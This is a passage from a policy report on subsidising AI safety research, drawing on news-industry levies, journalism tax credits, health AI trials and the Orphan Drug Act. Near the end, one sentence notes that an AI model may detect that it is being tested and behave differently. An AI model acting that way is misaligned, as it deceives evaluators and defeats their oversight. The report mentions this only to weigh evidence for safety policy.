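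If both labs raised their safety share to 12%, the Treasury would have to pay out $20 million or raise the charge to 3%, so the rate would need regular adjustment. A lab would gain as much from relabelling other work as safety work as it does under a tax credit, but at its competitors' expense. Spending is also a crude measure of danger. West could collect its $10 million and then release a dangerous model, so a charge of this kind would not replace safety rules.

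No bill in Congress appears to combine the two in this way. The closest suggestion is to earmark revenue from an AI tax, as the United States earmarks gasoline tax for highways. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* lists AI safety research among the things such a tax could fund.

### The replies from supporters of subsidies

Arbel's main reply is that a senator can support a tax credit without arguing for restrictions on American companies. This argument has some merit. When the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump dismissed them and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

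Taxes, however, may stand a better chance politically than rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that dislikes the trend, says anxiety about AI is producing a "cross-party consensus" for new taxes that includes Trump. The Tax Foundation lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who have advocated AI taxes. Arbel does not oppose them either, and an essay summarised on AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel* recommends taxation and a government right to pause AI as alternatives to nationalising the companies. The harder political problem is that the taxes with sponsors would fund jobs and cash payments.

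Arbel also replies that nobody yet knows what to require. Models often score better on safety tests because they are more capable, so a law written now might reward capability rather than safety. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly favor avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate competently later.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules. It is weaker against a charge or a liability rule, which lets the company decide how to be safe, and it doesn't apply to making developers pay for the research. Two percent of what Anthropic spent on research, training and internal compute in the first half of 2026 would have come to about $119 million, roughly three times the Alignment Project's first round.

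## Information integrity and public health

Australia has a charge on search engines and social networks that companies can reduce by spending money on news reporting. Canada pays part of journalists' wages through the tax system, and governments and foundations fund medical uses of AI. Nobody has yet run a credit for AI safety research, so these schemes are the closest thing to a trial of what officials can check.

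### Australia's charge and offset

Under a 2021 code, the Australian government could force a platform to bargain with publishers over payment for news. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, signed deals to prevent this, and publishers received more than A$600 million over three years, according to The Greek Herald's *Independent and ethnic media in Australia face uncertainty*. RNZ (2024) reported that the public broadcaster, the ABC, used some of its share to create more than 50 regional jobs. But a platform could avoid the code by dropping news, and in 2024 Meta declined to renew its deals.

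The News Bargaining Incentive, in force since August 2026, applies whether or not a platform carries news. KPMG's *Australia* (2026) sets out the mechanics. A company owes 2.75% of its Australian digital advertising revenue if that revenue exceeds A$250 million and it runs a social network with over 5 million monthly users in the country or a search engine with over 10 million. It can subtract 150% of what it pays to large news groups and 200% of what it pays to smaller ones. (Some press reports give a rate of 2.5%, which was an earlier version. Fahey, in *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay*, traces the increases from 2.25% in the April draft.)

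Suppose a platform earns A$2 billion from Australian advertising.

| What the platform does | Pays to publishers | Pays in charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals | nothing | A$55 million | A$55 million |
| Signs deals with large groups | A$36.7 million | nothing | A$36.7 million |
| Signs deals with smaller groups | A$27.5 million | nothing | A$27.5 million |

The gap is probably wider after tax. The platform cannot deduct the charge from its taxable income, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*, but it could normally deduct payments under a commercial deal. The platform therefore saves money by paying for news, even news it doesn't want. This is a much stronger incentive than a 25% credit, which leaves a lab paying 75 cents of every extra dollar of safety research.

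The discount reduces what news outlets receive, because the government passes any charge it collects on to them. In the example, outlets as a group would get A$55 million if the platform refused every deal and A$36.7 million if it signed with large groups. ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News* reports a similar gap in the government's own estimates, which are A$200 million to A$250 million a year through deals and A$350 million to A$400 million if the platforms pay the charge.

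A platform needs deals with at least eight news groups to claim any offset, and no group can account for more than 25% of the charge. Under these rules, deals with four large groups could offset the whole charge, while the other four deals could be tiny.

### The first responses

In November 2026 Google ended an agreement worth about A$3 million a year with some two dozen small publishers and told them the new law had made it reassess its position, according to HeadTopics' *Neues Mediengesetz*. Google argues that the incentive gives it no reason to strike commercial deals and says it will sign no new ones, though it still has agreements with more than 90 news companies. Later that month, 东方财富网's *谷歌取消与澳大利亚广播公司每年1500万澳元的协议* (2026) reported in one line that Google had also cancelled a deal with the ABC worth A$15 million a year.

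At the 200% rate, A$3 million paid to small publishers could offset A$6 million of the charge. A company trying to reduce the charge through deals would keep such a contract, unless the publishers did not qualify or its other contracts already offset the full charge. So Google may have decided to pay the charge. But when the incentive was only a proposal, The Greek Herald was already reporting that Google wanted to leave the small publishers' deal, so the law is not the whole explanation.

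The charge also applies retroactively, to financial years that began as early as January 2025. Deals count only if the platform completed them before its year ended, so a company whose year ended in December 2025 was eight months short of the time it needed to respond to the final terms. The government had given warning by announcing the plan in December 2024, but for that first year the scheme will mostly raise money.

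The government will give a tenth of whatever it collects to the national news agency and very small outlets (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). It will divide the rest among the companies that apply, based on how many full-time editorial workers each employs. A worker counts as 1.2 if the business is smaller or regional, or serves diverse communities. If the fund held A$100 million and the applicants had 4,500 workers on this weighted count, companies would receive A$20,000 per weighted worker.

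Editorial workers are people who find, verify, report or edit news. Presenters and opinion writers do not count, although many media companies wanted presenters included. Companies must provide evidence of their headcount and maintain that headcount for the following year, and those that fail to report face a penalty of A$43,680. A publisher can take both platform money and a share of the fund. UTS notes that the minister must review the scheme, but the review need not be independent.

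This mostly does not apply to AI developers. A chatbot that answers without searching the internet does not count as a search service, but a search engine that uses AI to summarise its results does.

### Canada's wage credit

Canada subsidizes newsrooms' wages for journalists through the refundable Canadian Journalism Labour Tax Credit, which began in 2019. The credit now covers 35% of an eligible employee's wages up to C$85,000, for a maximum of C$29,750 a person. The wage cap was C$55,000 until 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian journalism labour tax credit*.

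CityNews' *Ottawa boosts journalism tax credit by $501M, extends eligibility to broadcasters* (2026) reports that the budget of 5 November would keep the higher rate, which was about to expire, and extend the credit from written news to audio and video. The two changes would cost C$501 million over five years and C$85 million a year after that. The budget also has C$134 million over four years for the Local Journalism Initiative, which pays for reporting in communities with little coverage. Scire's *A government that 'gets it'* (2026) reports that the initiative would become permanent.

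For a newsroom with 20 reporters, each paid C$70,000, the credit is worth C$490,000 a year at 35%. At the original rate of 25%, it would be worth C$350,000, and the C$140,000 difference equals the pay of two reporters.

Unlike the proposed US credit for safety research, this credit has no baseline, so a newsroom that cuts ten jobs still receives it for the jobs that remain. This is deliberate because the credit is meant to slow a decline, and requiring growth would exclude most newspapers. As a result, the cost of each job saved depends on how many jobs would have been lost without the credit. The credit is worth C$24,500 for each of the 20 reporters. If half their jobs would have been lost without it, the government pays C$49,000 for each job saved. If only two would have been lost, it pays C$245,000.

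There seems to be no good published estimate of which is closer. One would be hard to make because the credit reached all qualifying outlets at once, leaving few similar newsrooms to compare them with. Readers' behaviour is no easier to measure. Canada also offered people a 15% credit on digital news subscriptions, a small version of Arbel's credit for buyers of safe AI. It covered subscriptions only until the end of 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Supporting Canadian journalism*.

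The best evidence for subsidizing journalism comes from places that lost a newspaper. The finance researchers Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in 2020 that after a US newspaper closed, local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, or about $650,000 per bond issue. Lenders presumably charge more where no reporters are watching how officials spend, and local taxpayers bear that cost whether or not they bought the paper.

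### Who decides what counts as news

A newspaper cannot claim the Canadian credit until the government designates it a qualified journalism organisation. The Independent Advisory Board on Eligibility for Journalism Tax Measures reviews applications and gives the Minister of National Revenue what the Government of Canada (2023) describes as an independent assessment and a non-binding recommendation. The board's *Annual Report 2022-2023* records that the cabinet appoints the members, so the board is independent of newsrooms but less independent of the government they report on.

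Much of the assessment is ordinary payroll checking. An eligible employee must work at least 26 hours a week and spend at least three-quarters of that time producing news, which timesheets and published stories can show. It is harder to judge whether an outlet produces original news of adequate quality. *Liberals dangle $501M in media subsidies as CRA vets newsrooms*, published by Juno News, a conservative outlet that opposes the subsidy, notes that the tax agency can review published stories, check whether reporters verified facts and sought contrary views, and withdraw an outlet's designation. The article raises the concern that newsrooms will shift their editorial line to please the agency.

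Juno News gives no example of this happening, and it concedes that the agency cannot dictate positions or approve stories in advance. Checking whether a reporter called the other side is also quite different from ruling on who was right. Still, the worry has some force because the credit is all or nothing. The newsroom of 20 would lose C$490,000 a year if it lost its designation, and an editor would know that without being threatened.

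Australia's fund carries less of this risk because it bases payments on the number of workers, though the media regulator still has to register each company first. However, an outlet that reports carelessly gets as much per worker as a good one, and companies have some reason to move staff into jobs that qualify for funding.

Canada also has a scheme in which companies pay. Google won an exemption from the Online News Act by agreeing to pay news outlets C$100 million a year. Meta blocked news in Canada in 2023 and was still doing so in November 2026, according to *Miller declines comment on reported Meta deal to restore news content* (Karadeglija, 2026). Canadian readers therefore see less news from reliable outlets on Facebook and Instagram than before the law.

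### Newsroom credits in US states

New York and Illinois both enacted tax credits for newsrooms in 2024. New York's covers half of the first $50,000 of an employee's pay, up to $300,000 for each business, and the state capped the total at $30 million a year for three years. At the maximum credit of $25,000 per employee, that is enough for 1,200 jobs a year.

Illinois set aside $5 million a year for five years for a tax credit that gives employers $15,000 for each local journalist and another $10,000 if the position is new. The extra amount is a sensible way to encourage hiring while still supporting newsrooms that can only keep their current staff. The credit counts against the income tax that employers withhold from wages, so outlets without profits can use it.

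California instead negotiated with Google, which spent a record sum on lobbying while the legislature considered two bills that would have made the company pay for news. In August 2024, Google and the state agreed to a joint fund that was to receive $125 million over five years. Local News Matters reports that first-year pledges came to less than half of what the two sides had promised. Governor Newsom's 2026 budget proposal then dropped all future state money for the fund, according to Local News Industry Pulse.

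A tax credit pays whoever qualifies until the legislature changes the law, while California's fund depended on each year's budget and on Google's goodwill. Legislators had also shelved the bills that gave Google a reason to agree.

### Grants on misinformation

The United States funded work on false information through research grants, and there the objection about judging truth prevailed. NSF's largest such program gave 12 teams up to $750,000 each in 2021 to build tools for trustworthy communication, then gave six of them $5 million each, for a total of about $39 million. One team, at the University of Michigan, worked on helping platforms find posts that broke their misinformation rules.

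In February 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a report arguing that NSF was paying for automated censorship. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order against federal involvement in limiting lawful speech. That April NSF announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation and cancelled about 400 awards, many of them on other subjects such as diversity.

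Supporters of the research fairly point out that studying how rumours spread censors nobody, since a sociologist who counts how often people share a false story has no power to remove it. The critics' case is stronger for tools that help a platform decide what to take down, because somebody has to tell the tool what is false and the government was paying for the tool. A narrower programme that separated the research from the tools might have been easier to defend, but NSF did not separate them either when it cancelled grants by subject.

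Expert review did not protect these awards, and public grants for AI safety face the same political risk. Canada's tax credits for newsrooms have lasted longer, partly because thousands of people's wages depend on them.

### Marking what AI has made

Provenance marking records where a picture, recording or text came from, which avoids most disputes about whether the content is true. In one common method, a camera or an AI image generator attaches a record of how it made the file and signs that record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and if someone has altered the picture, the signature no longer matches. Another method hides a faint statistical pattern, or watermark, in the content.

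A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that a caption is accurate, and a genuine photograph of one riot can illustrate a false story about another. A missing signature shows even less, because most authentic pictures have none and a forger can remove one.

Governments have put little money into research on the risks of AI-made content. In November 2024 a group of them announced just over $11 million. South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years, Australia's science agency promised A$2.2 million a year, and the United States promised $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency. The US government shut that agency the following year, so it may never have paid its share. Canada has also made a modest contribution through its network on fake evidence in court.

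Legislators have mostly preferred requirements to subsidies for identifying AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act obliges providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, and California requires the largest providers to offer the public a free detection tool. Requiring marks is reasonable because marking costs little for a company that already runs the generator, and an inspector can test it by generating a picture and looking for the mark. Subsidies make more sense for research on marks that survive cropping and editing, because no single company has much reason to share that research.

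### Paying for AI in health

Public health has far more money. The table lists some of the larger or better-documented commitments.

| Funder | Amount announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health, Bridge2AI | $130 million over four years from 2022 | data that researchers can use to train medical AI |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | $262.5 million over five years from 2023 | a network for forecasting outbreaks, partly with AI |
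| NHS AI Diagnostic Fund, England | £21 million from 2023 | software that reads chest X-rays and scans |
| ARPA-H, a US health research agency, to the non-profit Every Cure | $48 million over three years from 2024 | AI that looks for new uses of existing drugs |
| UK government, EDITH trial | £11 million from 2025 | testing AI in breast screening |
| Gates Foundation and OpenAI | $50 million by 2028 | AI tools for 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa |
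| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no end date | curing diseases, and protecting society against AI risks |

The headline figures are promises, not totals of payments by late 2026. The programs' terms give a rough idea of how much has been paid. Bridge2AI has reached the end of its four years and Every Cure's contract has a few months left, so most of that money should have gone out. The CDC network is a little over halfway through its term. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced their scheme only in January 2026, and its $50 million includes technology and technical support as well as cash. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, and it has presumably paid out very little of the $25 billion it promised.

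Paying for software doesn't guarantee that hospitals will use it. Researchers at University College London studied the NHS diagnostic fund and found that hospitals took between four and ten months longer than planned to sign contracts. By June 2025, 23 of 66 hospital trusts were still not using the software with patients. An audit of whether the money went to eligible hospitals for eligible software would not have detected these problems.

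The accuracy of outbreak detection systems is easy to overstate, because a system that issues many warnings will get at least one right. The fix is to record forecasts before the event and score them afterwards, as the CDC does in its yearly flu forecasting exercise. Google's Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, looked impressive at its launch in 2008. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that it had later overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC recorded.

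In drug discovery, regulators already check the product, so vouchers and the US tax credit for rare-disease drugs can rely on their review. In a 2025 trial of rentosertib, a lung disease drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the result is promising but preliminary. Even a large trial would test only whether the drug works, not how much AI contributed to its discovery. To pay for AI's contribution, a funder would need to know whether chemists would have found the same molecule without it, and how much later.

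### A trial of AI in breast screening

A Swedish trial of AI in mammography comes closest to a fully verified benefit. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers led from Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

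The researchers then waited two years to see which women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings. These interval cancers matter because screening either missed them or took place before they were visible, and they tend to be more dangerous. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
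| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a randomized trial of breast cancer screening, the group screened with AI had more cancers found, no increase in false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Few claims about AI have evidence this good. The trial assigned women to the AI group at random, the researchers chose what to measure before they saw the results, and a cancer diagnosis does not depend on anyone's opinion of the software.

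The 80.5% is the share of the AI group's cancers that were found at screening, 338 of 420. The other group had only 355 cancers in total, although the groups were randomly assigned and almost exactly the same size. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, the AI group's share would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening.

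Some of those extra cancers must be ones that would have surfaced later, and finding them early may save lives. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial cannot yet separate the two groups, and it did not measure deaths. The fall in interval cancers is better evidence of benefit, but with numbers this small, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 13. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse on this measure, and it did.

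A funder that paid for each cancer found would reward software for picking up harmless ones. Paying for a reduction in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would reward the right outcome, but even a study of 106,000 women was too small to settle whether the payment was due. For now, a health service could most safely base a contract on the saving in radiologists' time.

Verification on this scale is slow but not very expensive. The British EDITH trial is due to include nearly 700,000 women for £11 million, or about £16 each. The Swedish trial took almost five years from the first mammogram to the full result, and by then the software company had surely released newer versions. Arbel's safety certificates would have to change once or twice a year.

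### What can be checked in each field

| | News | Health | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an auditor can count | journalists and wages | patients, treatments, spending | researchers and computing |
| Agreed measure of success | none for whether the public is better informed | illness and death | only for narrow tasks, such as finding a planted trigger |
| Fair comparison | rare, because credits reach every outlet at once | random assignment | possible for a tool, not for a catastrophe that has never happened |
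| Main political danger | officials judge what is true | fairly small | officials or companies judge what is safe |

A credit for safety research would resemble the newsroom credits, since an auditor would count staff and computing without assessing the quality of the work. Canada's rule that staff spend three-quarters of their time on news could be adapted for safety staff, but their work would be harder to check. Journalists' work is published every day, while a safety researcher's output may be a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

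Some safety tools could be tested in a trial like the Swedish one. A company that runs thousands of AI agents could randomly assign half of them to a new monitoring system and count how many harmful actions each half completed. The trial could take days and cost much less than one run by a hospital.

The comparison with medicine does not hold for rare failures. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 uses in a row without a failure. That is feasible with software but never with patients, which is one reason to think AI safety could eventually have better evidence than medicine. But the women in Sweden were attending their ordinary screening appointments, whereas an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

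## Do tax credits change how much and what companies research?

A tax credit can lead a company to do more research, to research different things, or both. Supporters of a safety credit mainly hope it will move researchers and chips from capability work to safety work. Most studies measure only the total amount of research, because ordinary credits treat all research alike. They show fairly clearly that tax breaks increase research at small companies. The best evidence on whether credits change what companies research comes from a US law on rare diseases, which Arbel uses as the blueprint for a safety credit.

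### A British size limit

Britain gave smaller companies a more generous tax break for research than it gave large ones. In August 2008 the government doubled the size limits, raising the limit on total assets from €43 million to €86 million, so a company with €80 million in assets could now get the better terms. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation*, compared companies just below the new asset limit with companies just above it.

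A newly eligible company could deduct £175 from its taxable profit for every £100 it spent on research, while a larger company could deduct £130. Newly eligible companies that made a loss could claim cash instead. The after-tax cost of research fell by about a fifth for newly eligible companies and hardly changed for the others.

The comparison would fail if companies had lowered their reported assets to get under the limit. To avoid this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues sorted companies by their assets in 2007, before the change took effect, and found no unusual cluster just below the limit. They also tested false limits at every whole million from €71 million to €101 million, and the jump in patents was largest at the real limit.

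Their longer working paper, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation* (2022), covers 5,744 companies with assets between €61 million and €111 million. Those just below the limit spent about £63,000 a year more on research than those just above it, compared with an average of £74,000 before the change. They also filed about one extra patent a year for every 20 companies, a rise of about three-quarters. The gain lasted up to seven years. The extra patents were no worse than usual by measures such as how many later patents cited them. The rise in patents suggests that companies were not merely relabelling old spending as research, since that would have given them nothing new to patent.

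These are averages over a group in which only a small minority did any research, so a few companies account for most of the result. Most of those companies already did research, and the response was strongest among those that seemed short of money. A small company may be unable to borrow for a project it would like to do, because a bank cannot take an unproven idea, or the people working on it, as collateral. The tax break gave such companies cash for these projects.

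Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also looked for spillovers to other companies that patent in the same technology. In fields with up to 200 companies, the research that the tax break caused raised another company's patents by about 40% as much as it raised the company's own. They found no spillovers in larger fields, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because the method could easily miss the influence of one company's research in a large field. Few companies do AI safety research, so the result for small fields is mildly encouraging.

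### Larger companies

Economists measure the response by the user-cost elasticity, the percentage change in research when its after-tax cost changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, a 10% fall in cost increases research by about 10%. At the usual 5% significance level, the British data rule out an elasticity below 1.4 for research spending.

US estimates cover a similar range. In 2016, Nirupama Rao found from confidential tax returns for 1981 to 1991 that a 10% fall in the cost of research raised the average company's research spending relative to sales by 19.8% in the short run. Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded in an earlier literature review that a dollar of tax credit leads to a dollar of extra research, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

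The table applies three elasticities to a lab that would spend $100 million on safety research without a subsidy and then receives a 25% credit on all of it.

| User-cost elasticity | Safety spending with the credit | Extra research | Cost to the Treasury | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $115 million | $15 million | $29 million | 13% |
| 1 | $133 million | $33 million | $33 million | 25% |
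| 2 | $178 million | $78 million | $44 million | 44% |

Even with the highest elasticity, more than half of the subsidised research would have happened anyway. That is normal for a credit on all spending, and the credit may still be justified if the extra research is valuable enough.

A frontier lab is probably closer to the first row than to the last. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues note that most studies comparing companies by size, in countries including the United States, Spain, Israel, Italy and Ireland, found that subsidies had a larger effect on smaller companies. USC Schaeffer Center (2025), reviewing US corporate tax policy, concludes that tax breaks for bringing foreign profits home did not significantly increase research across the economy. The companies that used those breaks were mostly large multinationals that received a lot of cash and did not need it for research.

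In 2022, the United States began making companies spread their research deductions over five years. Mary Cowx, Rebecca Lester and Michelle Nessa found no change in research spending at the average affected company, but they estimated that the most research-intensive companies cut theirs by about $12 billion in the first year. Frontier labs are extremely research-intensive, so a change in how research is taxed might well affect how much they spend on it. However, the rule covered every kind of research, so the finding doesn't show whether a tax change would lead a lab to favour one kind over another.

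Spending can also rise faster than research. If the number of qualified researchers is roughly fixed for a few years, labs that compete for them with subsidised money will drive up their pay. Austan Goolsbee estimated in 1998 that ignoring this effect made research subsidies look 30% to 50% more effective than they were. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so part of any credit would probably raise their pay.

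### The Orphan Drug Act

Companies had little reason to develop drugs for rare diseases, because a clinical trial costs about the same no matter how few patients will buy the drug. In 1983 Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act, which gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of testing such drugs on people. It also gave an approved drug seven years of exclusive sales for its disease, during which the FDA would not approve a competitor's version unless it was clinically superior.

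At first a company had to prove that its drug was likely to lose money. This was difficult and expensive, and companies barely responded. A year later Congress replaced the test with a limit of 200,000 US patients. Officials later called that number arbitrary, but anyone could check whether a drug met it.

Arbel writes in AI Frontiers that the orphan drug tax credit created a category of drugs that the market had "effectively abandoned." *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports that the FDA approved ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Act and 274 between 2006 and 2015. But before-and-after figures are a poor guide to the credit's effect. *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy* (Crosby, Rajadurai and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 43 government schemes to increase clinical trials. Results were available for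 25, and all 25 were reported as successful, but most of the studies only compared trials before and after the scheme, and most had a moderate or high risk of bias.

Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, used a better method. He took a list of uncommon diseases that a patients' organisation had drawn up around the time of the Act, and counted the new drug trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994. The list included 1,023 diseases that were rare enough to qualify and 148 that were slightly too common. The average yearly counts were as follows.

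| | New trials a year, 1981–1983 | New trials a year, 1984–1994 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases, which qualified | 11 | 72 | 6.4-fold |
| Commoner diseases, which did not | 19 | 70 | 3.6-fold |

Trials for more common diseases also multiplied, although they earned no credit. Much of the growth for rare diseases would therefore have happened without the Act, but growth was about three-quarters greater for rare diseases. In Yin's statistical model, which makes the same comparison, the estimated effect of the Act is 68%.

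The comparison is limited because it has only three years of data from before the change, and trials for rare diseases were already rising steeply. Companies may also have dropped trials on more common diseases to pay for the rare-disease trials, which would make the Act look more effective than it was. (A safety credit would be meant to cause that kind of switch.) Yin therefore also looked at six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and AIDS, that lost eligibility after passing 200,000 patients. New trials for them fell by about 30% relative to similar diseases that still qualified. The finding is fairly solid because the two tests have different flaws and both indicate that the incentives mattered.

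### Where the effect faded

The response was strongest in the first three years, when the number of new trials for rare diseases was 182% higher than it would otherwise have been. The later effect was less than half as large. Yin attributes this to companies starting with drugs they had already discovered but had not thought worth testing.

For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, trials doubled at first and then fell back. For diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, the initial rise was larger and most of it lasted. This difference matters a great deal for AI, but Yin's evidence for it is thin. Only nine of the 1,023 rare diseases had more than 100,000 patients, and the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

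A later study, *R&D and market size* (Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile, 2021), supports this. It examined FDA designations, which formally make drugs eligible for the incentives, from 1983 to 2016. The gap in yearly designations between the most common and the rarest eligible diseases was 5.6 times larger after 2008 than in the Act's first decade. By then Europe and Japan had introduced their own incentives, so companies had more reason to invest in rare diseases generally, and they mostly chose the less rare ones.

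Tax credits do less for drugs with small markets because they reduce the cost of research without raising a drug's revenue. If a trial costs $100 million, a 50% credit reduces the cost to $50 million. A drug that would earn $60 million becomes worth testing, but one that would earn $20 million would lose money even with a 75% credit. Yin (2008) reaches the same conclusion in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*. Exclusive sales rights also favor drugs with large markets, because they add more to a large income than to a small one.

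In the first eleven years, companies started at least one new trial for 226 of the 1,023 rare diseases on Yin's list, and none for the remaining diseases, nearly four-fifths of the total.

It is also hard to say how much of the 68% came from the credit. Yin treats the exclusive sales period as unimportant, reasoning that patents already protected most orphan drugs. But Bagley and colleagues report that exclusivity outlasted the patents for half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, almost exactly the years Yin studied. That share fell to 18% for drugs approved from 2005 to 2014. The 68% is therefore best read as the effect of the whole package of incentives.

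### Rare versions of common diseases

A company whose drug treats a common disease can still qualify for the credit by testing it on a small enough subgroup of patients. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but fewer than 200,000 Americans have its late stages, and the FDA granted orphan status to a drug called Spheramine for those patients. Yin suggests that its maker may have expected it to help everyone with the disease. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, so a company can collect the credit for a small group and then sell to a large one, which Yin calls balkanization.

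A company cannot advertise the unapproved uses, so for a very common disease it would lose more in sales than the credit is worth. Yin therefore expected companies to target rare subgroups mainly when a disease was just over the limit. After the Act, trials for qualifying subgroups of diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients grew more than five times as much as trials for subgroups of more common diseases. When the six diseases outgrew the limit, trials for the diseases themselves fell, while trials for rare subgroups of them nearly quadrupled.

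Some subgroups are medically real, because patients with different genes or symptoms can need different drugs. But doctors prescribed drugs approved for subgroups of common diseases more than three times as often as other orphan drugs approved for the same number of patients. The subgroup drugs were also about a third less likely to be new molecules.

Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the Act generated were for artificially divided diseases. At least about 10% of the trials would have been run anyway under another name. The other 15% were additional, but for drugs with markets large enough to need no subsidy. So most of the money went to the intended kind of research, even though companies knew much more than the FDA about who would eventually take their drugs.

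Yin suggests charging a drug company a fee once sales outside the approved use pass a certain level. A safety credit could similarly require a lab to repay it if the lab later used the method mainly to make its products more capable. That would be harder to detect, because prescriptions are much easier to count than uses of a training method.

### When Congress halved the credit

The December 2017 tax law cut the orphan drug credit from 50% to 25%. The House of Representatives had voted to abolish it. RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation, reported at the time that the cut was expected to save $32.5 billion over ten years.

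The law also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, but this made almost no difference to whether a trial was worth running. Under the old law, a company that spent $100 on a trial got $50 back as a credit and deducted the other $50, which left a cost of $32.50. Since it kept 65 cents of each dollar of profit, the drug had to earn $50 before tax to cover the trial. Under the new law, the cost was $59.25 and the company kept 79 cents of each dollar, so the drug had to earn $75. With an elasticity of 1, this 50% rise in the required earnings should eventually have reduced trials by about a third.

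An Ernst & Young report produced with the industry group BIO, and quoted by RAPS, estimated that 67 orphan drugs, a third of those developed over 30 years, would probably not exist without the orphan drug credit. This was the argument for keeping the credit, but it implies that companies would have developed the other two-thirds anyway. In BioCentury's *Not so bad*, drug developers and policy scholars said that even halving the credit would have little effect, because companies still had stronger incentives and could charge high prices.

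The data so far fit the second prediction better. A master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (Yang, 2022), compared trials for rare and common cancers before and after the cut.

| | New trials a year, 2010–2017 | New trials a year, 2018–2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cancers | 696 | 849 | up 22% |
| Common cancers | 956 | 1,150 | up 20% |
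| Rare cancers, paid for by companies alone | 228 | 314 | up 38% |
| Common cancers, paid for by companies alone | 362 | 447 | up 23% |

After adjusting for differences between the trials, Yang found a small fall for rare cancers relative to common ones, which could easily be due to chance. Company-funded trials are the best test, because trials funded by governments and charities cannot earn the credit. The raw figures for company-funded trials show no sign of damage.

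Two years is a short time, however, because companies plan trials long in advance. Cancer may also be a poor test, since insurers pay very high prices for cancer drugs. Bagley and colleagues found that orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name medicines rose from 7.3% in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–2016, and they question whether the Act still leads to drugs that would not otherwise exist. By 2017, the credit could have mostly rewarded research that companies would have done anyway, even if it was decisive in 1984. The companies most likely to have cut back are those working on diseases with a few hundred patients, and Yang's comparison does not examine them separately.

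### Vaccines and cars

Governments can also change what companies research by making some products more profitable. Amy Finkelstein studied three US policies that did this for vaccines. In 1991 health officials recommended a hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance for older people, began to pay for flu vaccines. An earlier law protected the makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. Finkelstein reported in 2004 that new clinical trials for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold compared with those for other diseases. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about six cents more research spending a year.

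That response is larger than the one Yin found for the Orphan Drug Act, although the two studies cover different diseases and policies. The three vaccine policies gave companies more customers or lower legal costs for a vaccine that worked, but did not subsidize research.

Cars are a closer parallel to AI, because the same companies developed both a cleaner technology and a dirtier one. Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues examined car industry patents from 80 countries in a 2016 study. When fuel prices, including tax, were 10% higher, companies filed about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Fuel taxes therefore moved companies' inventors from one kind of work to the other, which no study has clearly shown a research credit to do.

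They also found that companies tended to keep researching what they had researched before. Carmakers with many engine patents went on inventing engines, and those with many clean patents went on inventing clean cars. AI labs have far more experience with capability research than with safety research, which will make them slow to change. But a credit that built up large safety teams could still have effects after it expired, and this is probably the best argument for Arbel's hope that a modest incentive could change a lab's culture.

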